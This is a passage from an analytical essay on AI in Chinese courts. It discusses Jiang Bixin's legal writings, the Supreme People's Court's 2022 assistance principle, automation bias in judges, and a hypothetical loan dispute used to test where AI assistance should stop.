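Jiang's 2010 article is a good reply to it. People were already asking who is responsible when the state hands a public task to someone else before AI, and he and Shao addressed that question with ordinary legal tools, such as the definition of a public body. Ms Zhao's case needs the same tools. The 2024 ethics article is easier to criticise, because its abstract asks rule-makers to pursue "goodness, truth and beauty", and it's hard to see how a judge would use that to decide a claim.

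The court's opinion also supports part of Liu Yanhong's argument. The disputes were plainly real by 2026, but the judges dealt with many of them by applying existing laws.

*中国人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century (二十一世紀), raises a different objection. It argues that fear of AI leads people to demand early, strict and comprehensive regulation, as if every risk would arrive at once and every system were the same. A law built only around a list of risks can then miss how the technology develops.

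Jiang traces many of the risks to a mismatch between 能, what a system can do, and 智, roughly the intelligence that should guide it. He argues that the law should match both to the task (事). In Ms Zhao's case, the technology is simple, but the program is unsuited to its task. It is good at comparing records but can't tell when one is out of date, and the county has let it decide whether she has money for food.

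Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan's abstract partly avoids this objection because it proposes rules that vary with the period, subject, environment and field, rather than the same strict controls on every system. But it gives no method for deciding which systems need which rules, and a test that matches each system to its task would be a useful addition. Under this test, the county should not let the program decide alone, but Jiang's 2010 rules would still be needed to establish who must correct the refusal.

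## How far does he think AI should go in deciding cases?

Jiang has no confirmed public statement on AI in judging, either from his years as a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court or since he left its leadership in April 2020. Which tasks he would give to machines and which he would keep for judges is therefore unknown. In December 2022, the court told judges that AI may help them but may never decide a case for them. There is no evidence that Jiang influenced this rule.

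### What his other writings suggest

Jiang wrote both of his 2024 articles after leaving the court, and neither abstract addresses how far AI should go in deciding cases. In one, Jiang and Wang Xin connect building a digital China with modernising "political-legal work", the Party's term for the work of courts, prosecutors and police together, but they give no rule for what a program may do in a courtroom. In the other, Jiang and Liu Zhuoquan discuss the ethics of AI in general and do not mention judging.

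His 2010 article with Shao Changmao is more useful, although it concerns government offices, not courts. Its rule that the government must carry out coercive measures in person could extend to civil judgments, because a court can seize the loser's property to enforce them. A judge could then leave the work surrounding a decision to a program but would have to decide the case personally. This is an inference from the article, and Jiang may not accept it.

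Jiang sees formal justice (applying the same rules in the same way to everyone) as the means to substantive justice (reaching a result that is right for the people involved). Ma Changshan (2020) argued in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* (on the effects and limits of judicial AI) that in complex cases AI can promote formal justice but can hardly achieve substantive justice. If Ma is right, a program can help apply the rules consistently, but someone else has to check whether the result is just.

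Ma, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, thought the technology could make justice more visible to the public and the courts more effective. But he doubted that an algorithm's decisions could be fully objective or precise, and he wanted rules and remedies for those decisions to develop alongside the technology. A litigant who believes a program misled the judge needs a way to raise the problem and have another person review it.

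### The court's 2022 rule

The court set out its position in *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), a 20-article opinion on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts. Under its assistance principle, AI may not replace a judge's ruling, however advanced the technology becomes, and judges may use AI output only as a reference. The judges who decide a case remain responsible for it. Users can also choose whether to accept AI's help and can stop using it at any time.

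The opinion is generous about the tasks AI may assist with:

- In routine work, it can sort electronic files, fill in case details, separate simple cases from complex ones and produce transcripts.
- In the case itself, it can help examine evidence, find statutes and similar cases, and draft and check documents.
- In court management, it can warn when a judgment departs from the usual range and look for irregular conduct by court staff.

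So under the court's rule, a program may work on both fact-finding and the weighing of evidence, as long as a judge makes the ruling. This makes the rule easy to adapt to better technology, but the protection it offers depends almost entirely on how carefully the judge reviews the program's output.

The opinion's workload targets are narrower than its list of tasks. AI was to reduce judges' routine work markedly by 2025 and greatly by 2030, when it was also to support the whole process at a high level. Drafting the reasons for a judgment isn't routine in the way that sorting a file is, because judges often discover that a first impression was wrong by writing out their reasons.

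The court also required that its AI systems be explainable, testable and verifiable. But it owes that duty to the bodies that review the systems, and the opinion does not clearly give litigants the right to see how a program reached its suggestion. The remedies Ma calls for would require more than the opinion provides.

In *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector*, Cao (2022) reported that the court emphasized the judge's role and aimed to have a competent AI system by 2025. These priorities are compatible if AI gives judges more time to think, but they conflict if courts use the saved time to give each judge more cases.

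### The case for wider use

Chinese courts have a strong practical reason to want help from AI. Zhuhao Wang, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told an interviewer for the AI Now Institute that the first challenge facing the courts was the limited number of judges, which he linked to a reform of court personnel. A litigant who waits months because no judge is free also suffers an injustice, and warnings about AI do not remedy it.

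Shenzhen introduced an AI-assisted trial system in 2023 that covers filing, document review, hearings, drafting and 85 other workflows, according to China Daily (2025). The system cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. It follows the Supreme People's Court's templates and proofreads automatically, so it should also catch errors that a tired judge might overlook, such as wrong names and missing sections.

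The claims for the whole country are larger. In July 2022, Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* reported a statement by the Supreme People's Court that AI had a role in every verdict. According to a report on the system, it had cut judges' workload by more than a third. "A role" could mean anything from correcting a date to recommending a sentence, so the statement is better evidence of how widely courts had installed the system than of how much it influenced their decisions.

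Enthusiasm of this kind was already common in the court system during Jiang's time there. In October 2017 Cui Yadong, then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, published *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, which described Shanghai's courts as moving from big data and the internet to AI. Cui was promoting a programme that his own courts were running, and his views can't be taken as Jiang's.

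Wang Wenyu, a doctoral researcher at Chongqing University, went further than the court later did. In *The Possible Space, Inherent Limit and Prospect of Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) argued that AI is faster, more neutral, more stable and more predictable than a human judge, and better at treating like cases alike. He did not think it could replace judges completely. He proposed giving simple cases and routine work to AI and leaving difficult cases to people. He also proposed selecting cases better, disclosing algorithms and strengthening protection for the parties' procedural rights.

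This division is attractive for cases that nobody really disputes. If a bank sues over a credit-card debt and the customer admits owing it, a program could calculate the sum, and a person could step in whenever either side objected. But under the 2022 opinion, a judge would still have to make the ruling.

The argument from consistency is weaker than it first appears, because consistency helps only when the answer is right. A program that applies a rule wrongly will repeat the mistake in every case, whereas judges' mistakes vary. Courts therefore need an independent way to check the program's answers.

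### A loan between friends

Suppose Luo sends his friend Sun 80,000 yuan by phone, with no written contract. Sun opens a noodle shop, which closes after a year. Luo sues to get his money back, calling it a loan. Sun says it was an investment in the shop, and that they both lost out.

At filing, a program reads Luo's complaint, fills in the form and classifies the case as a private loan. It then suggests the faster track for simple cases, because the sum is modest and the payment record is clear. This saves time, but the classification follows Luo's version of events, and if Sun is right, there was no loan. Under Wang Wenyu's scheme, the same step could decide whether a human judge hears the case, so he was right to list case selection among the things that need improvement.

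During document review, the program searches two years of messages and pulls out the ones that mention money. In one, Luo writes that Sun can "sort me out when the shop is doing well". A lender might say that to a friend who can't repay yet, and an investor might say it about a share of the profits. Finding the message among thousands is useful, but the program can't settle what Luo meant.

The judge can find out at the hearing, where she asks Luo why he never mentioned a repayment date and asks Sun why he never showed Luo the shop's accounts. A program can produce the transcript. It could perhaps also flag that Sun's answer conflicts with an earlier message, so that the judge could ask him about it. If it did so only after the hearing, Sun would lose the chance to explain.

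The same problem arises with outside information. Chen reported that the smart-court system could access police, prosecution and government databases. A search might show that Sun had borrowed from other people that year, which would make Luo's account more plausible. But the judge should not rely on this information until both men have seen it and had a chance to respond.

The program next looks for similar cases. Suppose it finds 50 disputes over transfers between friends, and the person who sent the money won 45. In many of those cases the defendant may have offered no explanation for the payment, while Sun has a lease, a business licence and a plausible story. Before the judge can use the figure, she has to decide whether the cases are really similar, and she can't do that by counting outcomes.

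Finally, the program drafts a judgment ordering Sun to repay. The assistance principle allows this because the judge can accept, change or discard the draft, and she is responsible for whatever she signs. If she finds for Sun instead, the system may warn her that her ruling departs from the usual pattern. She can still issue it, but she has to be confident enough to ignore both the draft and the warning.

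Jiang does not say in his known writings what she should do about either. His view that judges reach just results by interpreting rules would support her departing from the pattern if the evidence justified it. His concern for formal justice would also require her to explain why this case differs from the other 45.

### When a busy judge meets a finished draft

Whether AI is only assisting depends on what the judge would have done without it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, is strongest when checking the suggestion takes effort that accepting it doesn't. Luo's judge might need an hour to reread the messages and compare the earlier cases. If the draft took five minutes and nine other files are waiting, she has good reason to skim it and sign.

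The judge would then be responsible for a decision she had barely made. Making her liable for mistakes gives her a reason to check the program's answer, but no extra time to do so. It may even push her towards accepting that answer, because a judge who follows the usual pattern is easier to defend than one who departs from it and turns out to be wrong.

For several years, judges' limited use of the tools may have been the more common problem. Zuo Weimin, a law professor at Sichuan University, found in *热与冷* ("Hot and cold", 2019) that Chinese policymakers and academics were more enthusiastic about legal AI than their counterparts in many other countries, but that its results in the courts were disappointing. He blamed poor preparation, weak research methods, insufficient legal data and technical limits, and wanted law schools to bring in statisticians and computer scientists.

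Some of that has changed. The Shenzhen system drafts documents quickly enough to be useful, and in November 2024 the Supreme People's Court released its own legal language model, Faxin (法信). But better drafting does not solve the data problem Zuo raised. A model trained on past judgments also learns the courts' mistakes, and a test that compares its answers with past outcomes will count a repeated mistake as a success. A better test would include cases that higher courts later overturned and check whether the model spots the error.

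Zuo's findings are also a reason to be careful with official figures, since a court can install a drafting tool on every judge's computer and report full coverage while many judges ignore it. A tool that judges don't use poses little threat to the assistance principle. The threat grows as the tools improve, because judges then have good reason to trust them most of the time and get less practice at noticing errors.

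Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, discussed legal argument in the age of AI in his article *人工智能时代的法律议论*. He accepted that AI makes outcomes more consistent and predictable, but warned that it can turn legal argument into a formality and encourage algorithmic discrimination. In Sun's case, his lawyer may argue excellently at the hearing, but it will do little good if the judge already has a draft against him and is only looking for reasons to keep it. Ji wanted legal experts to supervise the systems and designers to leave room for interpretation and argument. For a start, the program could withhold its draft until after the hearing.

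Automatic supervision puts a different kind of pressure on judges. In *论数字法院*, an article on "digital courts", Jia Yu (2024), the president of the Shanghai High People's Court, described data models that continuously check the quality of trials and enforcement and warn of risks. Jia insisted that the judge remain the central decision-maker, that judicial data be secure and that the models be reliable. CGTN (2025), China's international state broadcaster, presented a "digital court" pilot in Kunshan, near Shanghai, as a glimpse of the future of justice.

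Such checks could catch a judge who takes bribes or forgets a legal deadline, but they could also undo part of the 2010s reform that limited court leaders' power to approve other judges' rulings. A warning sent only to the judge can serve as a reminder. If the head of her division also receives it, the process may work much like the old approval system, except that software would generate the first objection.

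Private companies may also gain influence. Chen quoted a Chinese law professor who warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". A company that decides which earlier cases count as similar can affect the result in Luo's case without mentioning Luo or Sun.

The court's president, Zhang Jun, has since spoken more firmly. In his work report to the legislature on 9 March 2026, he opposed the unchecked use of AI in courtrooms and warned that relying on algorithms could make judging less fair, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). This agrees with the 2022 opinion, but Zhang warned about reliance as well as replacement. Reliance is much harder to detect, because a signed judgment doesn't show how long the judge spent on it.

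Courts could measure the difference by asking judges to record a provisional view before opening the program's draft, then tracking how often judges changed their view after reading it and how often they revised the draft. They could also put known errors in test files and count how many judges catch them. If judges with heavy caseloads missed far more errors than colleagues with time to read, the remedy would be to give each judge fewer cases, whereas many courts hope AI will let judges handle more.
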